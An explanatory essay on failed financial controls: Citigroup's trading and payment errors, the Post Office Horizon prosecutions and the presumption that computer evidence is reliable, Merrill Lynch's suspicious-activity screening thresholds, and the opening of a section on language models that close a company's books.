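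At 8:56 a.m., a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 hard blocks, which traders could not override. The rest were soft blocks, which they could. The warning about the basket's total value (its "wave notional") was at the bottom of the list and gave no amount: "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". At five seconds a line, reading the whole list would have taken about an hour. The trader could instead cancel everything or override all the soft blocks with one click, and chose to override them.

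A final box then asked for confirmation of 291 orders worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The FCA traced the basket through Citigroup's systems:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
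| Remained available until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Exchanges completed only $1.4 billion of the sales, partly because the trading algorithm was spreading the orders over the rest of the day. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

The staff who monitored trading did not stop it. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about orders above $25 million and did not escalate them. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market and calling other Citigroup desks to find the cause. A separate monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

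The trader found the error at 9:07 a.m. while checking a risk system to make sure a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The system should have shown a positive exposure of $1.075 billion, but it showed a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing rapidly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10:30.

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000, each after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine covered four years of weaknesses in trading controls, not only this error.

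Both regulators treated the missing limit as the most important failure. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The London desk had only a soft warning at $100 million. The FCA found that a hard block would have prevented the incident. Citigroup also had a block on orders that were very large compared with a stock's normal daily trading. This would have stopped the whole basket, but Citigroup applied it only to orders that bypassed its trading algorithms.

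The regulators also criticised the pop-up, a clear example of alert overload, in which a person sees so many warnings at once that they cannot pick out the important ones. But overload does not explain why the trader accepted the final confirmation, because it showed a single total, about 3,400 times the intended amount. The trader may have stopped examining the figures after seeing the expected 58 million.

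Habit may also have contributed to the 2022 error. After a small loss on the same desk in November 2020, a trader told the firm that pop-ups appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. People who see mostly unnecessary warnings have good reason to expect the next one to be unnecessary too. Neither regulator found that habit caused the 2022 error, and their notices do not state how often traders dismissed warnings. Citigroup may not have known either, since its internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides in this order system were appropriate.

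### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The public details come from the bank and from the Financial Times, which cited an internal account and people familiar with the matter, so they are less certain than the regulators' findings about 2022.

A check for possible sanctions violations blocked four payments, totalling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. Citigroup cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. According to *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (The Irish Times, 2025), the amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but did not.

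Fortune (2025) reported that a second official, who had to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next business day, also missed the error. Ninety minutes after the credit appeared, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. The bank reversed the entry several hours later.

No money left the bank. In CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*, a Citigroup spokesperson said that the entry was between two of the bank's own ledger accounts, that a payment of this size could not have gone through, and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving. If this is right, the customer and the bank were better protected than the two failed checks suggest, and the error was easy to correct because the bank only had to reverse an entry in its own ledger. If the money had gone to outsiders, the bank might have had to sue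 to recover it, as Citibank did after mistakenly paying lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon.

Poor design best explains how the error began, since the screen required the employee to remove zeros that should not have been there. The second official's failure to catch it is harder to explain. Someone who looked at the amount should have noticed $81 trillion, so the official may have approved the payment without looking, which would suggest complacency. But the screen may also have made the amount hard to read. The published accounts do not describe what the official saw or how many other payments were waiting.

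The Financial Times also reported that Citigroup had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before. Judging how reliable the bank's reviewers were would also require knowing how many similar errors they caught.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so 10 of every 1,000 wrong payments get through. If the second reviewer misses 70% of the errors that the first missed, 7% (0.1 × 0.7), or 70 of every 1,000, get through.

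This can happen even when the second reviewer is careful. Suppose one error in seven is hard to see on the approval screen, and each reviewer catches every easy error but misses 70% of the hard ones, without knowing what the other decided. Each reviewer would miss 10% of all errors (1/7 × 0.7) and so catch 90% in a test on a random set. Yet both would miss 7% (1/7 × 0.7 × 0.7), because the first reviewer removes the easy errors and leaves only hard ones for the second. A third reviewer would reduce the share missed to only 4.9%, and getting it below 1% would take eight reviewers in total.

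The experiments on shared checking suggest that reviewers can also make less effort because they know someone else is checking, which would make the result worse. None of the accounts of Knight or Citigroup gives actual miss rates, so the 70% is only an illustration. But it shows why a bank cannot multiply its reviewers' individual scores to work out how safe its payments are.

A second check is more useful when it uses different evidence from the first. The Citigroup employee who caught the $81 trillion error noticed it in the account balances, where it was probably much easier to see than on the entry screen. The London trader discovered the $444 billion basket in a separate risk system, after the order system had shown a misleading total. At Knight, a second technician would probably have found the missing copy by listing the code on all eight servers, but might have missed it by only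 reading the first technician's notes.

### Why a hard limit is different

Adding a reviewer makes a wrong payment less likely to get through but does not limit its size, so a payment that both reviewers miss could be for $500 or $500 million. A hard limit does not stop errors below it, but as long as it functions, it stops every error above it, even when staff are tired or distracted. A soft warning may use the same threshold, but it depends on a person paying attention, so it is more like another reviewer.

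The $4 billion limit on Citigroup's New York desk would have stopped any $444 billion basket, but it would have allowed a mistaken basket of $3.9 billion, 67 times what the London trader wanted to sell. People therefore still have to look for smaller errors, which is easier if the system shows them a few relevant warnings instead of 711.

A limit also has to apply to the amount that can cause the harm. The London desk had a hard block of $2 billion on each stock order, but a basket of 349 orders could pass that block and still total almost $698 billion. Knight's unwanted trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a limit on trade size would have let nearly all of them through. A limit on the firm's total position could have stopped the router early.

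Hard limits can also fail unnoticed. In January 2021, Citigroup's technology staff turned off a control they considered redundant, and a software bug disabled the control against duplicate orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the fault remained undetected until May, when the firm sent an exchange more than a million orders for one stock, at about 600 a second. The exchange spotted the problem. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the control that should have produced it was off.

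People can also weaken a limit by changing it. Over about a year from January 2020, traders at Citigroup made some 985 changes to the maximum size in a system for quoting prices, including 31 increases, without the approval the firm's policy required. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the firm also raised the price move that would suspend trading in a stock from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the error in May 2022. Segregation of duties should therefore extend to the limits themselves, so that traders cannot raise the limits on their own orders.

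Testing can show whether a limit still works if it covers the whole route an order takes. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing controls within each system but never following an order from entry to final records. A firm could send an oversized order through a test copy of all its systems and see where it stops.

Setting a limit is a compromise, since one that is too low blocks legitimate trades and gives staff a reason to seek exceptions. Within two weeks of the 2022 error, Citigroup introduced a $4 billion limit on the total value of a basket in London and cut the limit on each stock order from $2 billion to $250 million. The lower order limit alone would not have been enough, because 349 orders of $250 million each would still total more than $87 billion.

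## The Post Office Horizon system: accounting shortfalls treated as proof

Unlike Knight and Citigroup, which bore the losses from their own errors, the British Post Office could pass such losses on to the people who ran its branches. Most were subpostmasters, self-employed people who typically kept a post office counter inside a shop. From 1999, they had to do their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon was conventional software, with no AI, that recorded transactions and calculated balances. Some of its faults produced false shortfalls, which the Post Office and the courts accepted as proof that money was missing.

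### From a balance to a debt

Horizon recorded the sales, withdrawals and cash deliveries at a branch and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each trading period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock and entered the result. If Horizon's figure was £50,000 and she counted £47,000, the branch had a shortfall of £3,000. The shortfall would be the same whether somebody stole the money, a clerk gave a customer too much change or the software recorded a transaction twice.

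Under the older standard contract, subpostmasters had to repay any losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error", and any caused by their assistants. In practice, the Post Office demanded payment for shortfalls that nobody had explained. To close the accounting period, a subpostmaster could put her own money in the till or choose an option called "settle centrally", which removed the shortfall from the branch's accounts and recorded it as a debt to the Post Office. Horizon had no button for disputing the figure, so anyone who disagreed with it had to telephone a helpline.

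Settling a shortfall created an obligation for the subpostmaster before anyone knew the reason for the difference, whereas settling a securities trade discharges an obligation that both sides have agreed on. The settlement made the totals match, as the unexplained $1,800 adjustment did in the month-end example, but the subpostmaster also had to pay the difference.

A subpostmaster who could not pay a shortfall and feared losing the branch might enter the amount of cash that Horizon expected. The accounts then balanced, but she had signed a false statement, and the Post Office could prosecute her for false accounting even if the original shortfall had never existed. Computer Weekly's *Government calls for expert views on computer evidence* describes the case of Jo Hamilton, one of the people convicted of this offence.

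Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, led more than 500 claimants in suing the Post Office. In March 2019, the trial judge, Mr Justice Fraser, rejected the Post Office's reading of the older contract. He held that the Post Office had to show that a loss was real and that the subpostmaster's negligence, carelessness or error had caused it.

### A delivery recorded four times

The High Court's judgment in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd*, handed down on 16 December 2019, dealt with the Horizon software. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020) report in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that the court found numerous problems with Horizon and ruled in favour of the subpostmasters. They are barristers who acted for the claimants, but the outcome is not in dispute.

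One of the faults was named after Dalmellington, a Scottish village where it appeared in October 2015. The subpostmaster there also ran an outreach service, a part-time counter away from the main branch. Horizon recorded £8,000 leaving the main branch for this counter in a sealed pouch. At the counter, the user scanned the pouch's barcode and pressed Enter to record its arrival. The screen should then have closed, but it stayed open, and each further press of Enter recorded the same pouch again.

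Because of a software fault, Horizon accepted one pouch four times. It recorded four deliveries of £8,000, or £32,000, although only £8,000 in cash had arrived. Leaving other transactions aside, Horizon therefore showed the outreach counter as £24,000 short. The counter's transaction list showed four deliveries entered by the user, which looks like a careless typing mistake.

Fujitsu looked for other cases and found 112 duplicated deliveries over about five years. Branches or Post Office staff had already corrected 108 of them. This is evidence in the Post Office's favour, since ordinary reconciliation removed most of these false balances. Reconciliation worked because a second record existed. The main branch had sent £8,000, so the outreach counter could not have received £32,000. But staff corrected the balances one at a time, and the fault remained in the software. A subpostmaster whose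 false shortfall came from a transaction with no second record was much less likely to get it corrected.

### Checks that used the same figure

Subpostmasters reported unexplained shortfalls. Pamela Stubbs, a claimant in the High Court's *Post Office Group Litigation*, had helped run her branch for more than two decades and had a good record. Post Office staff tried to get Fujitsu to explain the shortfalls at her branch. The judge noted that none of those staff gave evidence, so he could not tell what they had known or how many similar cases they had heard of. A helpline can record complaints, but to find a software fault, someone must compare complaints from different branches and examine the code.

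The Post Office also sent auditors to branches with large shortfalls to count the cash and compare it with Horizon's figure. The auditors could confirm that the branch held less than the figure, which the subpostmaster usually accepted, but they could not show whether the figure was right. A Horizon audit therefore resembled the earlier case of two reviewers who share one faulty record.

Remote access made the records less reliable as evidence of what a subpostmaster had done. Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, although the Post Office had maintained for years that nobody outside a branch could change its accounts. In the original version of Horizon, some entries they inserted could look as if someone at the branch had made them. Support staff may need this access to repair a damaged account, but without a clear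 record of each intervention, an entry under a subpostmaster's name does not prove that she made it.

In England and Wales, the Post Office often brought the prosecutions itself, which weakened what should have been the most demanding check, a criminal trial. It claimed the debt, investigated the alleged theft, decided whether to prosecute and held the evidence about the software. A company with proper segregation of duties would not give one clerk this combination of roles over a $48,000 payment.

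The Post Office also relied on Fujitsu to tell courts that Horizon worked. In July 2013, Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence had failed to mention faults he knew about. Convicted subpostmasters did not learn of this advice until 2020. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* says that evidence to the public inquiry showed the Post Office knew of bugs that a subpostmaster could not have seen but did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted.

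### Convictions, harm and redress

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, about 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of what happened to them, and at least 59 had contemplated suicide.

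Counts of the convictions vary. Some include only the Post Office's own prosecutions, while others add cases brought by public prosecutors across the UK. Solicitors Journal gives more than 700 convictions from 2000 to 2015. Flinders writes in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that the government introduced legislation in 2024 to overturn about 900, after more than 100 successful appeals.

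Far more people lost money than went to court. By 30 September 2026, the redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The government had settled 87% of the claims it had received. People with Horizon convictions have until 31 July 2027 to apply for redress. From November 2026, people who accepted a fixed sum for their shortfalls can ask for an independent review if they think it was too low. The fixed sum is £75,000, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*.

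The first volume of the inquiry's report covers the human impact and redress, and leaves the findings on who knew about the faults, and when, to the rest of the report. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* said the rest could not be published before September 2026. The police were waiting for it before recommending any charges.

### The presumption that the computer was working

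English courts had long presumed that a mechanical device such as a traffic light was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Parliament made an exception for computers in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Anyone using a computer-produced document as evidence had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the document.

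The Law Commission recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. Parliament did so in 1999, and from 2000 the general presumption applied to computers too. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the presumption is rebuttable. If the defence shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on it must prove that it worked.

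A subpostmaster could say that she had not taken the money, but it was hard for her to show that the system was at fault because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs and the reports from other branches. Hamilton told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove the computer was working. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office had supported the repeal in its response to the Law Commission's consultation.

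General reliability is also weak evidence about a particular shortfall. Suppose that in 100,000 monthly branch accounts, software faults create 50 large false shortfalls and theft creates 50 real ones. The software avoids such an error 99.95% of the time. Yet if these are the only two causes, the chance that a given large shortfall came from theft is

50 / (50 + 50) = 50%.

These figures are invented, but the calculation would apply to any system whose errors are about as rare as the wrongdoing it seems to reveal. A jury told only that the system is almost always right could badly overestimate the strength of the case.

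The practical argument for keeping the presumption is that computers now produce evidence in a very large number of cases. The Ministry of Justice warned that a revived section 69 could cover text messages, emails and social media posts. If prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, trials would take longer, including rape and fraud trials in which nobody seriously doubts the device. The ministry therefore suggested that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's balances, and exclude breathalyser readings and material that a device merely records, such as photographs.

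The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the Post Office convictions to "deliberate failures" to examine and disclose evidence, and says that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. The history of Capture, the accounting software that some branches used before Horizon, gives this argument some support. Flinders reports that a court convicted Patricia Owen, a Capture user, of theft in 1998. Section 69 was still in force then. In 2024, forensic investigators found a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture had caused shortfalls for which the Post Office blamed its users. No court had overturned a Capture conviction when Flinders wrote, so Owen's case does not show that section 69 failed. But a rule that a prosecutor can satisfy with a confident witness would have offered little protection against the Post Office.

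Solicitors Journal summarises the barrister Paul Marshall's argument that the Law Commission's reasoning behind the presumption was wrong to assume that most computer errors are visible to the operator and most result from what the operator typed. At Dalmellington, the log appeared to show a user entering the same delivery four times, so an investigator who expected operator mistakes would have taken it as confirmation.

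Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law in 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a copy of the parliamentary record, records that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 in February. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), by the law reform charity JUSTICE, supported admissibility requirements for computer evidence. In March, Chakrabarti proposed a narrower scheme that would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This answers much of the practical objection, because prosecutors would not have to prove the reliability of evidence that nobody disputes.

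She withdrew both amendments. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House in March 2026 that he expected the minister to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. He said this would leave in place the "absurdity" of presuming that computer evidence is reliable (Parallel Parliament). He also cited a letter in which the minister described stricter requirements abroad, such as Germany's requirement that systems meet formal test protocols before courts rely on their output. Lord Keen, for the opposition, supported removing the presumption and asked what had happened to the government's call for evidence, which had closed in April 2025 (Parallel Parliament).

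AI complicates any return to the old test. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both section 69 and the presumption were out of date, partly because police and courts now use systems with probabilistic outputs. A language model can operate as its developer intended and still give a false explanation of a payment, so proof that it was "operating properly" would be little evidence that the explanation was true.

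### Complacency and institutional defence

Horizon is often cited as a case of people trusting a computer too much. Automation complacency may well explain part of what happened at the start. An auditor who had seen thousands of correct balances had some reason to suspect the branch before the software, and so did a helpline worker. Experimenters have measured how people weigh evidence in simulated flights and medical images, but nobody measured how these auditors and helpline workers did so. They may also have been following instructions.

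Complacency does not explain the Post Office's conduct in the later years well, because someone who is merely complacent should become more careful when shown an error. The Post Office kept defending Horizon after repeated complaints and a 2013 legal warning about its expert witness. In 2015 it dismissed Second Sight, the independent investigators it had hired. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon had caused the shortfalls.

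This is institutional defence, in which an organisation protects a system because admitting a fault would expose it to claims or discredit its past decisions. The Post Office also had a direct financial interest, because it collected money from subpostmasters for shortfalls that might not exist. The evidence supports institutional defence as the main reason the error lasted so long. It does not show that every employee knew the balances were false, and The Independent's account of the inquiry's first volume says only that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty. Nigel Railton, the chair of the Post Office (2025), said in his apology that many people had made harmful choices over two decades and that the organisation had not listened to postmasters.

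The two problems need different remedies. Training an auditor to notice automation bias might help her question a balance, but it would do little if her employer then ignored or withheld what she found. In the March 2026 debate, Lord Beamish said the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, according to Parallel Parliament. Whatever the merits of that appeal, the Post Office already had the Horizon findings when it decided to oppose it, so inattention can hardly explain the decision.

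### What a person needs to contest a balance

In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer error could make a case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

A person blamed for a shortfall first needs the underlying records in a form they can read. At Dalmellington, the useful evidence was the pouch's barcode, the time of each entry and the amount that had left the main branch, because the cause could not be found from the £24,000 total alone. The records must also show any change that support staff or software made, and the organisation must keep them for as long as it may pursue the debt or a conviction may stand. Arbuthnot pointed out that Capture users could not be expected to have kept documents for more than 25 years.

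Her own records may still not reveal a software fault, because a single false balance looks like human error. She also needs the supplier's log of known errors and reports of similar problems elsewhere. Fujitsu kept such a log, but the subpostmasters could not consult it. The organisation should have to search the log and disclose relevant entries before it demands payment, since she cannot ask for a document she has never heard of. If suppliers object that a full list would help attackers or reveal trade secrets, they could give the sensitive entries to an independent expert under a duty of confidence.

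That expert, or another independent reviewer, must be able to examine the software and question the supplier. The organisation claiming the money must not be able to end the review because it dislikes the findings. Second Sight had technical expertise but no protection against this. The amount should remain recorded as disputed during the review. If the person has to pay first, as many subpostmasters did, she may run out of money before anyone examines the system.

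Fully investigating every £20 discrepancy would cost more than it could recover. For small sums, the organisation could provide the records and the relevant known errors, then write off what it cannot explain. It could reserve expert review for large or repeated shortfalls and for any case that might lead to dismissal or prosecution. If an AI system helped produce a balance, the records should also include the documents the system read, the model version and the original output. Without that output, a person disputing the balance might be responding to a different explanation from the one used against her.

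## Merrill Lynch: suspicious activity that software kept from reviewers

On 29 June 2026, the SEC fined the US broker-dealer Merrill Lynch $7.5 million over screening software that left suspicious activity off the list its reviewers checked. Such a failure can give no sign that anything is wrong, whereas Horizon showed subpostmasters a shortfall. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) describes software that compared risk scores with a fixed threshold and never calls it AI, so the case is evidence about conventional automation.

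### From event to case

US broker-dealers must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces the law against money laundering. A firm must file a suspicious activity report if, for example, it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that money comes from crime or that a transfer has no lawful purpose. A report does not prove that the customer committed a crime.

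Merrill relied on the monitoring programme of its parent, Bank of America, but remained responsible for its own reports. The bank's software, Event Processor, collected alerts about potentially suspicious "events" from automated monitoring systems and employees. It combined the events into Event Groups and gave each group a risk score. A group that scored 20 points or more became a case, and an investigator decided whether to file a report. Nobody investigated a lower-scoring group unless later events raised its score.

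Events also expired. If a group had not become a case after 13 months, the software "retired" its 13-month-old events without investigation and formed a new group from the more recent ones. A money launderer could therefore stay below the threshold for investigation indefinitely by spacing out transfers. Suppose, with invented figures and scores that simply add up, that a customer's transfer in January is worth 9 points, another in October is worth 8, and a third the following March is worth 6. Together they would total 23 and trigger an investigation, but by March the software would already have retired the January transfer, leaving a score of only 14.

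Employees' referrals of suspicious activity went into the same software, so they could also end up in a group that nobody investigated. The SEC did not state how many points a referral added or whether any referrals ended up in such a group.

### What Merrill and its parent knew

The software did not send groups below the threshold to investigators, but Bank of America and Merrill had regularly reviewed samples of them since before April 2020. The companies used these samples to estimate what share of the groups would require a suspicious activity report (SAR) if investigated, which they called the "SAR Yield". The SEC found that some groups below 20 points had high estimated yields, sometimes higher than those of groups above the threshold. The companies did not lower the threshold until December 2023, at least three years and eight months after the earliest such result the SEC cited.

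The SEC's findings cover reports that Merrill failed to file between 8 April 2020 and 10 September 2024. The order calls them "numerous" without giving a count, and puts the underlying transactions at hundreds of millions of dollars. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026) refers to hundreds of reports, but the SEC (2023) used the word "hundreds" for an earlier case against Merrill, which concerned reports from 2009 to 2019. The activity in the later case included large transfers in round amounts and transactions by people whom Merrill had already reported.

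Stempel reported for Reuters that Merrill neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. The SEC also censured the firm, its third such case since 2017. The regulator took into account that the companies had reviewed the groups below the old threshold again and that Merrill had then filed many late reports. Bank of America told Private Banker International that it maintained "rigorous" practices and continually improved its systems.

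The SEC named no individuals and did not explain why the companies left the threshold unchanged for so long. A larger case against the parent company, Bank of America, suggests a reason. In October 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against the bank for violating money-laundering and sanctions laws. FinCEN imposed $1.2 billion of that total, but agreed to credit against it a $750 million penalty from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of national banks, so the two penalties overlap (IBTimes UK, *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties*, 2026).

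Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), a law firm's account of FinCEN's findings, describes repeated warnings in validation reports that risk weights were badly set and that reportable activity fell below the threshold. In 2021 the bank lowered its weights overall and presented the change as a "case load reduction" with a "permissible" loss of reports. FinCEN found that management had focused on resources and that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. This looks more like a decision to save money than complacency, at least at the parent. Bank of America admitted the facts and violations in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), including that it acted wilfully, which in these cases can mean reckless disregard.

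The SEC concluded that the sampling gave Merrill reason to suspect that certain groups below the threshold would lead to reports. This reasoning is open to question, because the duty to report applies to particular transactions, and a sample can show that perhaps 4 in 100 groups are reportable without showing which four. Merrill settled, so no court considered the point. The reasoning could also put a firm that tests its system and ignores the result at greater legal risk than one that never tests. But avoiding tests would be a poor defence for a bank, because US law separately requires banks to have their programmes independently tested.

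### Why a reviewer of alerts cannot find the missing items

Let *p* be the share of reportable groups that the software turns into cases, and *c* the share of those cases that investigators correctly recognise. The firm then reports *p* × *c* of the reportable groups. If *p* is two thirds, a third of the groups go unreported even if investigators make no mistakes. A second reviewer can raise *c* but not *p*, because both reviewers receive only the cases the software creates.

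The omission errors in the flight-simulator experiments were easier to prevent because the students could still have looked at the gauges. Event Processor gave investigators only the groups that had reached 20 points, so training investigators to be more alert would not have helped them find the rest. Adding planted errors to the investigators' queue would not have helped either. To test the threshold, the bank would have had to enter invented transactions at the start of the process and see which ones became cases.

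The figures that managers usually watch can improve as the failure gets worse. Suppose investigators receive 1,000 cases a month and file 200 reports, a yield of 20%. If the bank raises the threshold, they might receive 400 cases and file 120 reports. The yield is now 30%, the queue is shorter and there are fewer false alarms, but the bank files 80 fewer reports a month. A manager who saw only the yield, the queue and the false alarms could reasonably conclude that the software had become more accurate.

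### Testing below the threshold

To find out what a screening system misses, investigators have to examine a random sample of the items it left out, as thoroughly as they would examine a case. In the example with 1,000 cases, suppose the software also created 9,000 groups with scores below 20 that month. Investigators sample 550 of them and get these results:

| Risk score | Groups | Groups investigated | Reports required | Estimated total |
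|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 to 19 | 2,000 | 200 | 8 | 80 |
| Below 10 | 7,000 | 350 | 1 | 20 |

The 200 groups from the middle band produced eight reports, or 4%, which implies about 80 reports among all 2,000 groups in that band. The estimate for the lowest band is very rough because it rests on a single report from 350 groups. The software therefore seems to miss about 100 of 300 reportable groups, although most of the groups it leaves out are harmless.

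The bank could lower the threshold to 10. Investigators would then have 2,000 more cases a month, of which about 80 would lead to reports, or one in 25. Removing the threshold would add another 7,000 cases, of which perhaps 20 would lead to reports, or one in 350.

A better response may be to change the scores. Suppose that 20 of the 200 groups sampled from the middle band involve repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, the amount above which a bank must report a cash transaction. Suppose also that these 20 include all eight reportable groups. Their yield is then 40%, twice that of the groups above the threshold, so the software is giving this pattern too few points. If the bank raised the points for such deposits, about 200 groups would become cases instead of 2,000, and investigators would still find about 80 reportable groups. Merrill's own analyses showed higher yields below the threshold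 for certain groups, which suggests that the scoring was wrong as well as the threshold.

Lawyers have used the case against Merrill's parent, Bank of America, as a warning about AI. Crowley and Priamursky (2026), in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, say it is unclear whether the bank used AI, and describe its system as following fixed rules. They argue that if software with readable rules can fail for nearly seven years, AI tools that are harder to validate carry greater risks. The Merrill case supports this only in part. Sampling revealed the problem without anyone having to read the rules, and would work equally well on a trained model's scores. But AI would make it harder to work out why a suspicious group had received a low score, and so harder to correct the scoring.

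### Wires that the monitoring system missed

FinCEN's 2026 penalty against another broker-dealer, UBS Financial Services, concerned a different gap. In 2018, FinCEN had fined the firm $14.5 million, in part because weaknesses in its automated system left foreign currency wires inadequately monitored. Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* (2026) specifies that the wires went through commodities and retail brokerage accounts. The firm assured FinCEN that it would soon fix the problem, but it did not, and it then failed to properly monitor more than 50,000 wires worth over $10 billion. It did not tell FinCEN, which learned of the failure through its own investigation. The firm admitted wilful violations, and FinCEN fined it $125 million, a record for a broker-dealer under this law.

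As at Merrill, the firm knew of the weakness for years. But a sample of low scores, however large, cannot reveal a type of wire that never enters the monitoring system. To find such gaps, a firm has to reconcile a complete list of its payments with the list that the software processed, and do so again whenever it adds a product or a type of account. Legal 500 describes a similar gap at Bank of America, where high-risk customers deposited tens of billions of dollars in money orders and similar instruments with effectively no monitoring.

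### The cost of more alerts

Manual screening is still not a realistic alternative. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), a repost of the regulator's announcement, refers to trillions of dollars in transactions that the bank's system failed to monitor properly. People cannot read that many transactions, and they would find it hard to connect a deposit in one state with a transfer from another eight months later. A bank therefore needs software to select which transactions people review, and any selection will leave out some suspicious activity.

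After Bank of America adjusted its system, it identified nearly 8,900 reports it had missed, covering about $4 billion, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026). The bank expected the new settings, which select more activity for review, to add about 16,000 investigations a month and require 750 more employees. That is about 21 investigations a month per added employee, or roughly one per working day.

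If a bank lowers the threshold without hiring the staff, the suspicious activity waits in a queue. Crowley and Priamursky report that Bank of America had 200,000 alerts with no assigned investigator in 2024. By law, a bank generally has 30 days to file a report after it detects the relevant facts, and a late report may be of little use to the police. An overloaded team also has more reason to dismiss alerts quickly, as the Citigroup trader did with 711 warnings.

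Banks try to reduce the number of alerts to review by suppressing repeated false alarms, which can create another failure that goes unnoticed. Bank of America's system automatically released a payment if its alert matched one that an analyst had previously cleared. This saves time, but if the analyst had cleared the earlier alert by mistake, the system went on releasing similar payments. Such clearances should expire, and investigators should sample the payments released under them.

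Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End Developments in Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) describes guidance in which FinCEN sought to reduce the burden on firms and favour the reports most valuable to law enforcement, rather than simply seek more of them. Under this guidance, a bank does not have to report a transaction just because it is near the $10,000 cash limit, but it still has to judge whether the customer was trying to avoid the limit. More alerts also mean more investigations of customers who have done nothing wrong.

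Legal 500 recommends that banks set an objective tolerance for missed reports, which Bank of America lacked for most of the period. In the example above, a bank might accept missing 5% of reportable groups. The sample suggests it is missing about 33%, so it would have to change the scores, lower the threshold or hire more investigators. The manager who pays for the investigators should not set the tolerance alone, because each missed report saves that manager the cost of an investigation.

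## Language models that close the books

Merrill's software kept suspicious activity away from its reviewers. A language model that closes a company's books produces a full set of accounts that anyone can inspect. But the totals can all agree even when the underlying entries are wrong.

The evidence on these systems seems to conflict. In 2025, the software company Penrose let models keep a company's books on their own, and the balances ended up more than 15% off. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) found that accountants who used generative AI closed the books sooner and supported more clients.

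### AccountingBench

Penrose, which sells accounting software, published its test, AccountingBench, in the summer of 2025. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) describes the test data as one year of financial data from a real subscription software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Penrose compared the models' balances with those of a certified public accountant.

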